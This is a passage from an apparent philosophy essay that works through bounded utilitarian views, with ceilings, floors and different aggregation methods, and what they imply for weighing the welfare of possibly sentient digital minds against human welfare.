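Rank-discounted utilitarianism, which Tarsney also considers, does not discount everyone's welfare in this way. It gives the worst-off being the same weight however large the population is. Learning that digital minds are sentient would reduce the weight on the worst-off human only if some of the digital minds were worse off than that human.

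The case of the utopian historians, from Beckstead and Thomas, has the same structure. A 1% chance that the past was terrible dominated the choice, because welfare would matter far more if it was. An agent who gives digital minds a 10% chance of being sentient puts most weight on the possibility that they aren't, which is less strange because that possibility is also more likely. The result becomes strange again as the agent grows more confident that they are sentient. Someone who is 99% sure should still treat helping one digital mind as worth only about a hundredth as much as helping a human, and would have to be 99.99% sure to treat it as worth half as much.

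### How much depends on the assumptions?

The calculation assumes that either all digital minds are sentient or none are. One reason to assume this is that no digital mind is sentient, however sophisticated, if Anil Seth is right that consciousness is a property of living systems.

Even if computers can be conscious, some systems might be sentient and others not, depending on their design. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, notes that sentience requires valenced states as well as consciousness. These states are good or bad for the subject if it experiences them. A conscious system without them would feel neither pleasure nor pain.

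We can therefore write P as the product of the chance that digital sentience is possible and each mind's chance of being sentient if it is possible. If it is possible, and each mind's sentience is independent of the others', then the share of 10<sup>14</sup> minds that are sentient will be almost exactly each mind's chance of being sentient in that case. In every row of the table, each mind's overall chance of being sentient is 10%.

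| Chance that digital sentience is possible | Each mind's chance, if it is possible | Digital minds that count as much as one human |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 90,000 |
| 20% | 50% | 20,000 |
| 50% | 20% | 2,200 |
| 90% | 11% | 150 |
| 100% | 10% | 10 |

If each mind's chance of being sentient is entirely independent of the others', the ratio is again 1 in 10, as on the additive view. We then know almost exactly how much digital welfare there is, and we learn nothing about how close the world is to its ceiling from whether one particular mind is sentient. But modest doubt that applies to all the minds together restores much of the discount.

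*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) suggests that someone could reasonably give a 90% chance that sentience is enough for a being to matter morally, a 50% chance that certain computations are enough for sentience, and a 50% chance that some AI systems will soon perform those computations. If these chances are independent, they multiply to 22.5%. The first two concern general facts, which hold for every system or for none. Suppose we treat the third as each system's own chance, although that is not quite what it measures. On a bounded view, helping one human is then worth as much as helping about 6,200 digital minds, compared with between four and five on an additive view. The paper also argues that even a one in a hundred chance would be too high to ignore. Someone who accepts a bound can agree that the chance is 22.5% and still give one digital mind as little weight as if the chance were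 far below one in a hundred.

Another assumption is that digital minds have either full welfare or none. They might instead have a little welfare even if they lack conscious experience. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that there are good reasons to think some AI systems already have wellbeing, and Shiller notes that digital minds might have strong desires but few or no conscious experiences. If satisfying a being's desires is in itself good for that being, such minds could have welfare whether or not they are conscious.

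If digital minds could have even a little welfare without being conscious, the extreme discount would largely disappear. Suppose that a digital mind has a life as good as a human's and benefits as much from help if it is conscious, but has a hundredth of the welfare and gets a hundredth of the benefit if it is not. With a 10% chance of consciousness, helping one mind is then worth about a hundredth as much as helping a human. Almost all of that value comes from the possibility that digital minds are not conscious, because they would then benefit slightly in a world whose total value is still far from its upper limit.

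The minds in the example also have the same capacity for welfare as humans, but *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* considers minds that could benefit far more than we can. Participants in Caviola and Saad's survey doubted whether comparing welfare across such different minds makes sense. If it does, the bounded view implies that a greater capacity can make helping each mind matter less. Suppose that all 10<sup>14</sup> minds have a thousand times our capacity, and that helping one of them does a thousand times as much good if it is sentient. Their total welfare is then a thousand times larger, so marginal value in the worlds where they are sentient falls by a factor of almost a million. Helping 88 million of them would now matter as much as helping one human, instead of 90,000. If each had a thousandth of our capacity, and benefited a thousandth as much, it would take only about 12,000.

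### A reason to discount AI welfare, or to doubt the bound?

A defender of the bound can explain the discount as caution about how the whole world turns out. If digital minds are sentient, the world contains 100 trillion good lives and is going extremely well. If they are not, it contains only ten billion. A cautious planner gives priority to the case in which there is less good, and in that case only humans and other animals can benefit from help. On this account, if we learned that digital minds were sentient, their claims would be equal to ours, and the donor should help the 50,000 minds instead of the one human.

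The discount also reflects what is lost when we protect machines that aren't sentient. McClelland points out that the resources could have helped beings that are sentient, and that restrictions on AI could deprive many of those beings of its benefits. The usual argument for precaution is that wasting resources in this way is bad but neglecting sentient machines would be catastrophic. When only a single mind would be helped, the bound reverses that comparison, making the wasted resources worse than the neglect.

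Bounded utility does not reverse the case for protecting digital minds as a group. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes Emma, an emulated human brain that a company copies many times and puts through a process meant to make AI systems safe. It argues that even a 1% chance that Emma has moral interests makes the expected harm enormous, because there are so many copies. Suppose there are 10<sup>14</sup> copies, and the process deprives each of them of a tenth of a good life. With a 1% chance that they have moral interests, the expected loss on an additive view is 100 billion good lives. Under the running formula, it is as bad as losing 11 million human lives for certain. That is about 9,000 times less, but it would still justify very expensive precautions.

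The discount also makes evidence about sentience more valuable. If the donor could find out whether digital minds are sentient before choosing between the 50,000 minds and the human, the expected utility of the choice would rise by 56%. On an additive view it would rise by only 0.02%, because the donor would help the minds unless they learned that the minds were definitely not sentient.

McClelland thinks the question of consciousness is intractable but that we can investigate which systems have valenced states. If a system has none, it is not sentient, whether or not it is conscious. Suppose this research rules out sentience in all but a trillion of the 10<sup>14</sup> minds and leaves the chance that those trillion are sentient at 10%. Helping one of them would then be worth 1/37 as much as helping a human, up from 1/90,000, although we would have learned nothing new about that mind.

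Critics of the bound will object that, as this example also shows, a mind's practical importance depends on how many other minds would be sentient if it were, even if the evidence about that mind stays the same. A company that ran a trillion digital minds could reduce the importance of helping each one from 1/37 of that of helping a human to 1/90,000 by creating 99 trillion more. Under an additive view, the extra minds would only increase the number of beings the company has to consider.

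The defender can reply that if the new minds are sentient, creating them did enormous good, so we should expect less to remain to be done. But this does not explain why the company should now prefer a human's interests to those of 50,000 minds that might suffer a loss just as great. The reply is even weaker when sentience is very likely. If the probability of sentience is 99%, the remaining 1% of doubt makes one digital mind count a hundredth as much as a human, and it is hard to see why such a small doubt should matter so much.

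Tarsney describes three ways to respond to swamping: reject the theory of value, combine it with a special decision theory, or accept the implications. For average utilitarianism, Teruji Thomas has suggested a decision theory that divides the expected total welfare by the expected population size. Tarsney shows that this can favour an option that is worse however things turn out. Suppose two states are equally likely. The first option leads to one person at a welfare of 10 in the first state, or nine people at 20 in the second. The second option leads to nine people at 11 in the first state, or one person at 21 in the second. The average is higher under the second option in both states, yet Thomas's rule gives the first option a score of 19 and the second option 12.

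Under the corresponding rule for Bounded Expected Totalism, we would calculate expected total welfare first and then apply the utility function. Helping the digital mind would then once again be worth a tenth as much as helping the human. But because utility always rises with welfare, this rule ranks every gamble exactly as expected total welfare does, so the bound would no longer protect against fanaticism.

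Raising K is a less drastic response, but it also weakens the protection against long shots. If K were 10<sup>15</sup>, helping 12 digital minds would be worth as much as helping one human, even if 10<sup>14</sup> digital minds existed.

Someone could also accept the bound but give some credence to an additive view. Suppose they average the two views, weighted by their credence in each, and both views assign the same value to one life in an empty universe. A 1% credence in the additive view then changes the ratio from 1 in 90,000 to about 1 in 875, and a 10% credence changes it to 1 in 89. There are other ways to put the two views on a common scale, and Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in their Forethought essay that the most plausible ones tend to give unbounded views more influence.

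This compromise has a serious drawback. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if we deal with moral uncertainty by maximising expected utility, any credence at all in a reckless theory makes us reckless too. For the donor choosing between bednets and exotic hardware in an otherwise empty universe, the bednets are 1,000 times as good under the bounded view alone. If the donor gives the additive view a 1% credence, the hardware research becomes about 1,000 times as good as the bednets.

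## What if most digital minds are suffering?

The digital minds in the examples so far have mostly had good lives, but a fifth of respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey expected digital welfare to be negative on balance. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest in their Forethought essay that people might own digital beings as they now own software, and do whatever they like with them. Under a bounded view, the shape of the utility curve below zero determines how much large-scale suffering would count.

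The running formula has a floor at −1, and it flattens towards the floor just as it flattens towards the ceiling. We can remove the floor and keep the ceiling by using a straight line for negative totals:

u(W) = W / (K + W) when W is zero or more

u(W) = W / K when W is negative

The two parts have the same slope where they meet. The function is concave, meaning its slope never increases as welfare rises. Under any concave function, each additional sufferer counts for at least as much as the one before. A straight line is the mildest case, and the exponential function is far harsher because each additional sufferer counts for more than the last.

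In the table, K is 10<sup>12</sup>, nobody else exists, and each suffering mind has a welfare of −1, so its life is as bad as a good life is good.

| Suffering digital minds | Utility with a floor | Utility without a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>12</sup> | −0.5 | −1 |
| 10<sup>14</sup> | −0.990 | −100 |
| 10<sup>16</sup> | −0.9999 | −10,000 |

### Close to the floor

If 10<sup>14</sup> digital minds are suffering, raising one of them to a neutral life adds about 10<sup>−16</sup> to utility under the running formula, a ten-thousandth of what it would add if that mind were the only sufferer. This difference matters when something other than total welfare is at stake, as it does near the ceiling. Suppose a company assigns a fixed utility of 10<sup>−10</sup> to some profit. It should give up the profit to relieve 101 minds if there is hardly any other suffering, but with 10<sup>14</sup> sufferers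 it should keep the profit even if giving it up would relieve a million.

The floor can also make gambles preferable to safer options. Suppose a government could relieve half of the 10<sup>14</sup> minds for certain, which would raise utility from −0.9901 to −0.9804. Or it could try a scheme with a 2% chance of relieving them all and a 98% chance of multiplying their number by a million. Since utility can't fall below −1, the scheme's expected utility is above −0.98. The running formula therefore favours the scheme, and would still favour it if failure multiplied the suffering by any finite number.

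Moorhouse and MacAskill object to floors for this reason. In their version, an even chance of cancelling out the existing suffering can justify an even chance of adding an arbitrarily large amount. Most of the minds harmed by a failed gamble would be new ones, who would not have suffered at all if the government had chosen the sure option. So a defender of floors can't easily justify the gamble by pointing out that people in desperate situations take long shots.

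### Negative timidity and negative recklessness

The choice between timidity and recklessness also arises for bad outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas get the negative version by swapping "good" with "bad" and "better" with "worse" in their definitions.

- Negative recklessness: for any finite bad payoff x and any positive probability p, there is a finite bad payoff y such that y with probability p is worse than x for sure.
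- Negative timidity: take any standard you like for when two probabilities count as close. There is then some finite bad payoff x, and some pair of close probabilities p > q, such that x with probability p is no better than any finite bad payoff whatever with probability q.

We can adapt the deathbed story to show the difference. Someone faces a certain year of agony, and the devil offers to replace it with a 99.9% chance of ten years of agony. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by 0.1%. Every swap seems to make things much worse, yet after 50,000 of them the chance of any agony is below one in 10<sup>21</sup>. If each swap does make things worse and worseness is transitive, a certain year of agony is better than that tiny chance of 10<sup>50,000</sup> years. A theory is negatively reckless if it implies such rankings for every sure harm and every positive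 probability.

Under the running formula, with K at 100 years, the first five swaps make things worse and all the later ones make them better. Favoring the later swaps is called negative timidity. It implies that a person with a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years of agony should be glad to multiply those years by ten, or by any other number, if that cuts the probability by 0.1%.

For an expected utility maximiser, negative timidity requires a floor on utility, and negative recklessness requires having no floor. Beckstead and Thomas find both roughly as counterintuitive as the positive versions, but think their arguments are especially strong against negative timidity. A ceiling makes an agent extremely cautious about very good outcomes, while a floor makes it extremely risk-seeking about very bad ones, which they consider especially implausible.

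In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) rejects floors on the value of outcomes by comparing two hells. In Hell One, ten innocent people each suffer great agony for fifty years. In Hell Two, ten million innocent people each suffer equally great agony for fifty years minus a day. Average utilitarianism implies that Hell One is worse, because each person there suffers slightly longer. Parfit thinks Hell Two is worse, because it contains almost a million times as much suffering.

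Someone could deny that this extra suffering matters much by adopting what Parfit calls the Limited Suffering Principle, on which extra suffering matters less and less as the total rises. Parfit considers this much more implausible than the repugnant conclusion. Another person's extreme agony is just as bad however many others are suffering the same way. The running formula ranks Hell Two as worse, but the difference it assigns is negligible when enough others are already suffering.

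If the floor is only an attitude to risk, its defender can agree with Parfit that each person's agony is equally bad, but would still have to accept the government's gamble.

### Without a floor

A view with a ceiling but no floor can imply more caution about disaster than an additive view does. Suppose a project would create 10<sup>14</sup> flourishing digital minds, but has a one in a million chance of creating 10<sup>19</sup> suffering ones instead. On an additive view, the expected benefit is ten times the expected harm. With both a ceiling and a floor, the project is also clearly worthwhile, since success adds 0.99 and the chance of disaster subtracts at most a millionth. With a ceiling alone, the disaster has a utility of −10<sup>7</sup>, and the project's expected utility is about −9. Creating no minds is then better, because the ceiling shrinks the benefit but not the harm.

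Under the same function, a one in 10<sup>40</sup> chance of 10<sup>52</sup> suffering minds, the population of Bostrom's spacefaring civilisation, is bad enough to cancel a certainty of the best possible world. Beckstead and Thomas add that negatively reckless agents also have trouble with infinite payoffs. Such an agent considers any chance of infinite suffering worse than a certainty of any finite amount.

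Removing the floor on utility also brings back the problem of Pascal's mugger. In *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger threatens to simulate and kill an enormous number of people, who would be digital minds. If the mugger instead threatens to torture them, so that their lives are bad overall, a ceiling on utility doesn't help. With enough victims, paying is worth it however unlikely the threat is. A floor prevents this, because the threat can then never lower utility by more than 2.

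A large enough background population changes these results. If 10<sup>20</sup> good lives exist elsewhere, even the disaster with 10<sup>19</sup> suffering minds leaves total welfare far above zero. The curve is nearly straight there, so the project is worthwhile again. It is also worthwhile if 10<sup>20</sup> beings are already suffering elsewhere, because the function is exactly linear below zero. The extreme caution arises when the project could move total welfare across zero.

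Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that views with a ceiling and no floor, or a very low one, may favour human extinction. In one illustration, they give extinction a value of 0, the best feasible future 1 and the worst feasible future −10,000. A one in 10,000 chance of the worst future then makes extinction slightly better, even if the future will otherwise be as good as possible. They note that extinction might not be favoured if aliens would then settle our part of the universe, because the risk of a terrible future might be even higher with them in charge.

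### Adding up before or after flattening

The running formula subtracts the bad from the good before it flattens the result, so a trillion bad lives exactly cancel a trillion good ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this joint aggregation. Under separate aggregation, which they find more natural, we flatten the good and the bad separately and then combine them. If G is the total welfare in good lives and B the total ill-being in bad ones, the two methods are

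joint: u(G − B)

separate: u(G) + u(−B)

In their example, humanity can produce either ten units of good and one of bad, or five units of good and none of bad. Let K be one unit. Joint aggregation gives the first option 9/10, or 0.90, and the second 5/6, or 0.83. Separate aggregation gives the first option 10/11 − 1/2, or 0.41, and the second 0.83. The unit of bad lowers the first option's value by half a point when we flatten it separately, but barely changes that value when we first subtract it from the ten units of good.

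The methods also differ when vast amounts of good and bad nearly cancel. Suppose 10<sup>20</sup> digital minds flourish and 10<sup>20</sup> suffer, with K at 10<sup>12</sup>. Under joint aggregation, total welfare is zero, where the utility curve is steepest. If one in a million of the suffering minds is raised to a neutral life, utility jumps from 0 to 0.99. If the same number of flourishing minds become neutral instead, utility falls to −0.99. Changing the lives of one in two million of all the minds is therefore enough to move utility almost to its upper or lower bound.

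Moorhouse and MacAskill call this problem scale tipping. They imagine a million galaxies of bad things and just enough galaxies of good things to balance them. Adding a single common-sense utopia around one star would turn a future no better than extinction into a near-best one. They find it strange that such a small change could make so much difference.

Separate aggregation avoids this. If there is a floor, relieving the same 10<sup>14</sup> minds adds only about 10<sup>−14</sup>, because 10<sup>20</sup> sufferers have already brought the bad side of the sum very close to it. But the floor creates another problem, which Moorhouse and MacAskill describe. If 10<sup>20</sup> minds suffer and none flourish, all further suffering can lower utility by at most 10<sup>−8</sup>, while 20,000 new good lives raise it by twice that. Creating those lives would therefore be better than not creating them,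 even if it also created any finite number of new sufferers.

### One star in 10<sup>22</sup>

Under separate aggregation, a very small share of suffering can spoil an otherwise wonderful future. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future mostly great if it has more than half the value of the best feasible one, counting extinction as zero. They suppose the common-sense utopia is mostly great on its own, so a single star system of good things reaches at least half the upper limit on value. They then imagine a civilisation that fills all 10<sup>22</sup> stars we could reach and devotes one part in 10<sup>22</sup> of its resources to bad things.

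If bad things count as much as good ones, that one part contains a star system's worth of bad things, which is enough to get at least halfway to the lower bound. The good things in the other systems can't make up for this, because their value is already near the upper bound. If K in the running formula is 10<sup>18</sup>, the number of good lives in a common-sense utopia that lasts a billion years, the good side is almost exactly 1 and the bad side is −0.5, so the total is just under 0.5. If today's world wealth of $400 trillion were divided in the same proportion, about four millionths of a cent would go to bad things.

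Moorhouse and MacAskill think it plausible that the worst feasible world is much worse than the best one is good, in which case an even smaller amount of suffering would be decisive. If lives in the bad star system are ten times as bad as good lives are good, the bad side is −0.91 and the total is 0.09. These results assume that nothing outside our civilisation counts towards either bound. If the rest of the universe already contained vast amounts of both good and bad, the suffering in our one bad star system would barely lower the total on a view with a floor.

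### A small share of sufferers

We can now apply all four combinations to one population. Suppose there are 10<sup>14</sup> digital minds, of which 99% have good lives and 1%, or 10<sup>12</sup>, suffer. K is 10<sup>12</sup> again, and no one else exists. The third column shows how much utility would rise if the suffering minds had neutral lives instead.

| View | Utility of this world | Gain from preventing all the suffering | New good lives needed to make up for one more sufferer |
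|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, with a floor | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Joint, no floor | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Separate, with a floor | 0.49 | 0.5 | 2,500 |
| Separate, no floor | −0.01 | 1 | 10,000 |

On both joint views, preventing a trillion bad lives is worth about as much as creating a trillion good ones, and neither adds much because the world is already close to its ceiling. The floor makes no difference as long as the total is certain to stay positive. But we might be wrong about which minds are suffering. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the proportions are reversed and 99% of the minds are suffering. With a floor, the expected utility of creating this population is still 0.97. Without one, it falls to exactly zero, so creating the minds is no better than creating none. Someone who holds the floorless view therefore has a strong reason to find out how the minds would feel before creating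 them.

With separate aggregation and a floor, preventing suffering is urgent because there is so little of it compared with flourishing. If 99% of the minds suffered, the exchange rate would be reversed, and one new good life would make up for 2,500 more sufferers. On this view, preventing suffering matters less the more common suffering is.

With separate aggregation and no floor, each sufferer always counts the same, but good lives count for less as they become more numerous. This population is then slightly worse than no population at all, even though 99 out of 100 minds flourish. Preventing the suffering takes priority over almost anything we could do for the other minds. Moorhouse and MacAskill still think separate views without a meaningful floor are perhaps the least implausible bounded views.

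### Copying a society

Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, describe a consequence of limiting the value of good lives but not the badness of bad ones. Adding groups to a very good population can make it worse, and eventually very bad, even if each group has the same mix of good and bad lives as the original. Under separate aggregation without a floor, nine trillion digital minds, 1% of whom suffer, have a utility of 0.81. With the same proportion suffering, utility is just below zero for 10<sup>14</sup> minds and −99 for 10<sup>16</sup>. Even if only one mind in ten billion suffers, the society has negative utility once it has more than about 10<sup>22</sup> members.

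Beard and Kaczmarek adapt this case from Parfit's Absurd Conclusion, which concerns views that limit the value of good lives within each period but not across periods. Suppose an enormous population flourishes except for one unfortunate person in every ten billion. On such a view, the outcome is very bad if everyone lives in the same century and very good if the same lives are spread over ten billion centuries. Applying the limit to all of history removes the dependence on timing, but a society can still go from good to bad just by growing.

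A floor prevents that, but it has an equally strange effect on societies where most minds suffer. If 99% of 10<sup>14</sup> digital minds suffer, separate aggregation with a floor gives a utility of −0.49. Making 99 more copies of this society raises utility to about −0.01, because the extra sufferers barely lower the bad side, while the extra flourishing minds bring the good side close to its ceiling. The view therefore recommends copying an almost entirely miserable digital society, even though no risk is involved. Joint aggregation never recommends this, because copying such a society always lowers total welfare.

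The problem is worse if the floor is closer to zero than the ceiling is. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such views entirely implausible, because adding more and more of a mixture of many bad things and a few good ones to an empty world would first make it worse and then make it better. With a floor at −0.5 and the same slope at zero, a world of 10<sup>16</sup> minds, 99% of them suffering, would have a utility of 0.49, almost half that of the best possible world.

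Separate views also have to specify whether we add up whole lives or good and bad experiences. If we add up experiences, a population can be terrible even though nobody in it has a bad life. Suppose that each of 10<sup>16</sup> digital minds has good experiences that add one unit and bad ones that take away a hundredth of a unit. Every life is well worth living, but without a floor the world has a utility of −99. Parfit calls a similar result the Ridiculous Conclusion. In his version, a large enough population with a much higher quality of life than ours would be worse than ten billion people living as we do, because each of the better lives would contain some intense suffering.

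Parfit considers avoiding this by distinguishing compensated suffering, which occurs in a life worth living, from uncompensated suffering, which occurs in a life not worth living. The suffering in an extra person's good life would then not make the world worse, although that life would have been better without it. Adding up whole lives has the same effect, but it leaves the problem of the few people whose lives are bad overall.

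In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) later uses this problem to argue against ceilings in general. He argues that we can't plausibly say that bad lives matter less as they become more numerous, or that only good lives do. He concludes that the goodness of good lives, like the badness of bad ones, has no upper limit. Someone who accepts that conclusion and maximises expected welfare avoids both floors and the fear of growing societies, but again faces the problem of the donor who funds the hardware research and lets someone die of malaria.

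## Can a bounded view leave distant and past beings out?

Someone who can't accept letting a person die of malaria for a long shot may want to keep the ceiling but change what counts towards it. If W left out the ancient Egyptians and the inhabitants of distant galaxies, their welfare could not affect what we should do. We could leave them out by counting only what we can still affect, or by putting the ceiling on the difference we make. A third idea is to give humans, animals and digital minds separate ceilings, so that vast numbers of one kind don't weaken the claims of another.

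### Counting only our causal future

In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom (2011) looked for a way to keep theories that add up value from leading to paralysis in an infinite universe. Under one candidate, which Bostrom calls the causal approach, we should aim for the best causal consequences instead of the best world. Suppose an endless line of people have welfare levels of 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, and we can raise one person's welfare by 1. The total is undefined whether or not we do so, but the change we cause is a gain of 1.

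In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas consider a causal domain restriction for theories that depend on a background population. It applies these theories only to beings in our causal future, which is every place and time that a light signal sent now could reach. W then excludes everyone in galaxies now more than 16.5 billion light years away and everyone who has already died, so findings from Egyptology or the archaeology of the Indus Valley could not change its value.

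But the restriction still includes many beings we will never influence. The ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child would still have had to consider Egyptians born after her choice, since light could have crossed the Atlantic in a fraction of a second. Beckstead and Thomas's A, B, C case also still arises if we move the n lives from a distant galaxy to somewhere that a signal could reach but our choice does not affect.

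Tarsney and Thomas object that the restriction gives up one of the most appealing features of consequentialism, the idea that we have reason to make the world a better place. It is much harder to explain why improving our own future light cone should count in favour of an act that makes the world as a whole worse. Under Bounded Expected Totalism, this conflict arises only when there is risk, because a sure gain in our light cone is also a sure gain for the world.

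Their next objection is that two people who accept the same theory and know the same facts can work against each other. The example, which they credit essentially to Rabinowicz, uses average utilitarianism. Agent A must choose between X, a person with a welfare of 0 who will die before agent B acts, and Y, a person with a welfare of −1 who will live in B's time. B then chooses between Z, three people at 5, and V, one person at 6. Each agent wants the highest average welfare in their own causal future.

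| Choices | Average in A's future | Average in B's future |
|---|---|---|
| X and Z | 3.75 | 5 |
| X and V | 3 | 6 |
| Y and Z | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Y and V | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If A chooses X, B will choose V. If A chooses Y, B will choose Z, because three people at 5 do more than one at 6 to offset the unhappy person. A prefers 3.5 to 3 and so chooses Y. They end up with Y and Z, although both think X and Z would have been better.

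Bounded Expected Totalism avoids this particular conflict, because a change in the background never reverses its ranking of sure outcomes. But a worse conflict appears when the choice involves risk. Suppose K is 10<sup>12</sup>, and 10<sup>15</sup> digital minds will have good lives after A's choice but die before B's. B will choose between the sure plan for 10<sup>11</sup> good lives and the 5% chance of 10<sup>14</sup>. B no longer counts the dead minds, so B would choose the sure plan, while A thinks the gamble is 45 times as good.

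A can change B's choice by making half a trillion digital minds suffer in B's time. B's total would then start at −5 × 10<sup>11</sup>, where the curve bends the other way, and the gamble would gain B about 1.4 times as much expected utility as the sure plan. A values the suffering and the gamble together about 40 times as much as the sure plan without the suffering. So A creates the suffering minds, even though both agents would prefer the gamble without them.

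Bostrom also points out that we should give some probability to relativity or current cosmology being wrong, in which case we might be able to affect infinitely many lives. The expected value of the changes we cause would then be undefined. A ceiling and a floor help with an infinite gain or an infinite loss, since neither can have a utility beyond 1 or −1, but they don't help if we might cause infinitely many gains and infinitely many losses. Counting only our future light cone, whatever the physics turns out to be, would mean ignoring effects outside it even if we thought them quite likely, which Bostrom considers surely wrong.

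### What the causal future still contains

Tarsney and Thomas add that the causal future also contains a large background population, including most of the wild animals of the next century. This is a strong reply to an average utilitarian, for whom the number of beings matters, but a weaker one to the running formula, which depends on their total welfare. If 10<sup>14</sup> wild vertebrates have lives a thousandth as good as a good human life, they contribute 10<sup>11</sup> to total welfare. Adding ten billion people at a welfare of 1 brings the total to 1.1 × 10<sup>11</sup> and utility to about 0.1.

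Digital minds could therefore bring utility close to its bound. If 10<sup>14</sup> of them have good lives, utility rises from 0.1 to 0.99, however many good lives there were in the past or are in galaxies we can't reach. The background would be large again only if the reachable galaxies contained other civilisations, or if we were certain to have a huge number of descendants whatever we did.

Saturation under this restriction is also temporary. If everyone else's welfare stays at 10<sup>10</sup> good lives, one more good life adds 10,000 times as much utility after the 10<sup>14</sup> minds have died as it did while they were alive. A company could therefore make its promises weigh less against the welfare of its digital minds just by waiting for an earlier generation of them to die.

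### A ceiling on the difference we make

A difference-making bound puts the ceiling on a comparison. For each way things might turn out, we take the total welfare if we act and subtract the total if we do nothing. If D is the result, its utility is

u(D) = D / (K + |D|)

This answers the Egyptology objection completely, because the Egyptians add the same amount to both totals and so cancel out. Lives in distant galaxies also cancel out, even if their existence depends on the same event as the success of our project. In the A, B, C case, B was better by a factor of ten under the universe-wide formula, but C is now better by a factor of about a trillion.

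The bound therefore satisfies Separability for Options without being fanatical, so by Kosonen's Twin Earth argument it must violate stochastic dominance. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this a major problem for such views.

*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example that we can restate in trillions of good lives. A fair coin decides whether a distant galaxy will contain a trillion good lives, and we can choose between two projects.

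| | Total if heads | Total if tails | Difference if heads | Difference if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steady project | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lopsided project | 1 | 2 + x | 0 | 2 + x |

The steady project gives the world an even chance of containing one trillion or two trillion good lives, while the lopsided project gives it an even chance of containing one trillion or somewhat more than two trillion. If x is positive, the lopsided project is better by stochastic dominance.

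If K is 10<sup>12</sup>, the steady project makes a difference worth 0.5 for certain. The lopsided project has only a 50% chance of making any difference, and no difference is worth as much as 1, so its expected utility is below 0.5. The steady project is therefore better under the difference-making bound however large x is, even if the lopsided project could create 10<sup>52</sup> extra lives. Greaves and colleagues show that any continuous aversion to risk in the difference one makes leads to the same mistake when x is small.

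They conclude that such preferences cannot come purely from benevolence, which they understand as wanting the world to be better. They leave open whether an agent might have other moral reasons to care about making a difference. A defender who justified the bound as caution about how the whole world turns out can't accept this version, because that justification concerns the totals in the table, and the lopsided project is better by that measure.

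*Better difference-making views* suggests fixing this by sorting each option's possible outcomes from worst to best, then comparing worst with worst and best with best. Doing nothing leads to 0 or 1, the steady project to 1 or 2, and the lopsided project to 1 or 2 + x. Compared with doing nothing, the steady project now makes a difference of 1 either way and the lopsided project a difference of 1 or 1 + x, so the lopsided project is better.

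But the repair makes the view vulnerable to Wilkinson's Indology objection. The sorted view still ignores any fixed background and rejects fanaticism when the background is known. Because it now also respects stochastic dominance, it requires an agent whose uncertainty about the past is wide enough to prefer a long shot that they know they would reject whatever they learned about the past.

### Whose difference?

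The ceiling could apply to the difference one person makes or to the difference humanity makes, and the choice matters a great deal for digital minds.

If the bound applies to each agent separately, a donor who helps one digital mind makes a difference of one good life, no matter how many other minds companies have created. If there is a 10% chance that the mind is sentient, helping it is then worth a tenth as much as helping a human, rather than 1/90,000 as much.

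If a bounded view leaves distant and past beings out, agents who follow it can frustrate their own shared aims. Greaves and colleagues describe two people who each choose between a safe project and a risky one, and exactly one of the risky projects will succeed. We can adapt the case to two companies with rival designs for digital minds, exactly one of which produces sentience. Each company can run four trillion minds on its own design, or use its money to secure a trillion good human lives for certain.

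For each company, the sure thing is worth 0.5 and the gamble is worth half of 0.8, or 0.4. Both therefore choose the sure thing, and together they secure two trillion good lives. If both had built their minds instead, one design would certainly have worked, and there would have been four trillion. The risk each company avoided was only to its own contribution, not to the combined total.

Putting the ceiling on the difference humanity makes removes this conflict but brings the discount back, because 10<sup>14</sup> flourishing digital minds would take that difference close to the ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that this happens only if the ceiling is low enough that we could get fairly close to it with the resources we can reach. Otherwise the view remains nearly linear in practice.

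If K were 10<sup>54</sup>, the 10<sup>52</sup> minds of Bostrom's spacefaring civilisation would count for 99% of their full weight, and the ceiling would hardly matter. If K were 10<sup>18</sup>, so that a common-sense utopia lasting a billion years took us halfway to the ceiling, the same minds would count for only 10<sup>18</sup> lives. But 10<sup>14</sup> digital minds would still count almost in full, so only a much larger civilisation would reach saturation. If K were 10<sup>12</sup>, a population confined to Earth could reach it.

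It is also far from obvious what counts as doing nothing for humanity as a whole, though Greaves and colleagues allow for the sake of argument that we can define it. If humanity's absence would leave room for aliens to settle our part of the universe, a wonderful human future might make hardly any difference, or even a negative one.

### A separate ceiling for each kind of being

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* warns that minds which are extremely efficient at turning resources into welfare could make ordinary moral norms much more demanding for everyone else. A ceiling for each kind of being might prevent this. Instead of flattening one total, we would flatten three and add the results:

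u(human welfare) + u(animal welfare) + u(digital welfare)

The number of digital minds would then never weaken human claims. Nobody seems to have defended exactly this view, although some proposals come close.

*Moral Value for Sentient Animals*, a post on the Alignment Forum, starts from a similar worry about ants. There are about 20 quadrillion of them, so if each counted as much as a human, they would outweigh humanity by a factor of a few million. The post considers giving every species a fixed total moral weight, shared among its members. A hundred humans would then matter as much as ten billion, so we would have reason to reduce each population until its members were as comfortable as possible or the species risked extinction. Separate ceilings avoid that result, because a larger happy population always has a higher utility.

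Separate ceilings for humans and digital minds put digital minds at a disadvantage. Suppose there are 10<sup>10</sup> good human lives and 10<sup>14</sup> good digital ones, and each kind has a K of 10<sup>12</sup>. One human then counts as much as 10,000 digital minds, even if we are certain that the digital minds are sentient. Under a single ceiling, proof of their sentience would make their claims equal to ours.

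Separate ceilings also make the Egyptology objection worse. Under Bounded Expected Totalism, the background never affects the ranking of sure outcomes. With separate ceilings it can, because helping two digital minds is better than helping one human if there are few digital minds elsewhere, and worse if there are many. If 153 distant civilisations have each run 10<sup>52</sup> happy digital minds, so little room is left under the digital ceiling that all the digital minds we could ever create would together matter less than one human life. The ancient Egyptians also still count towards the human total.

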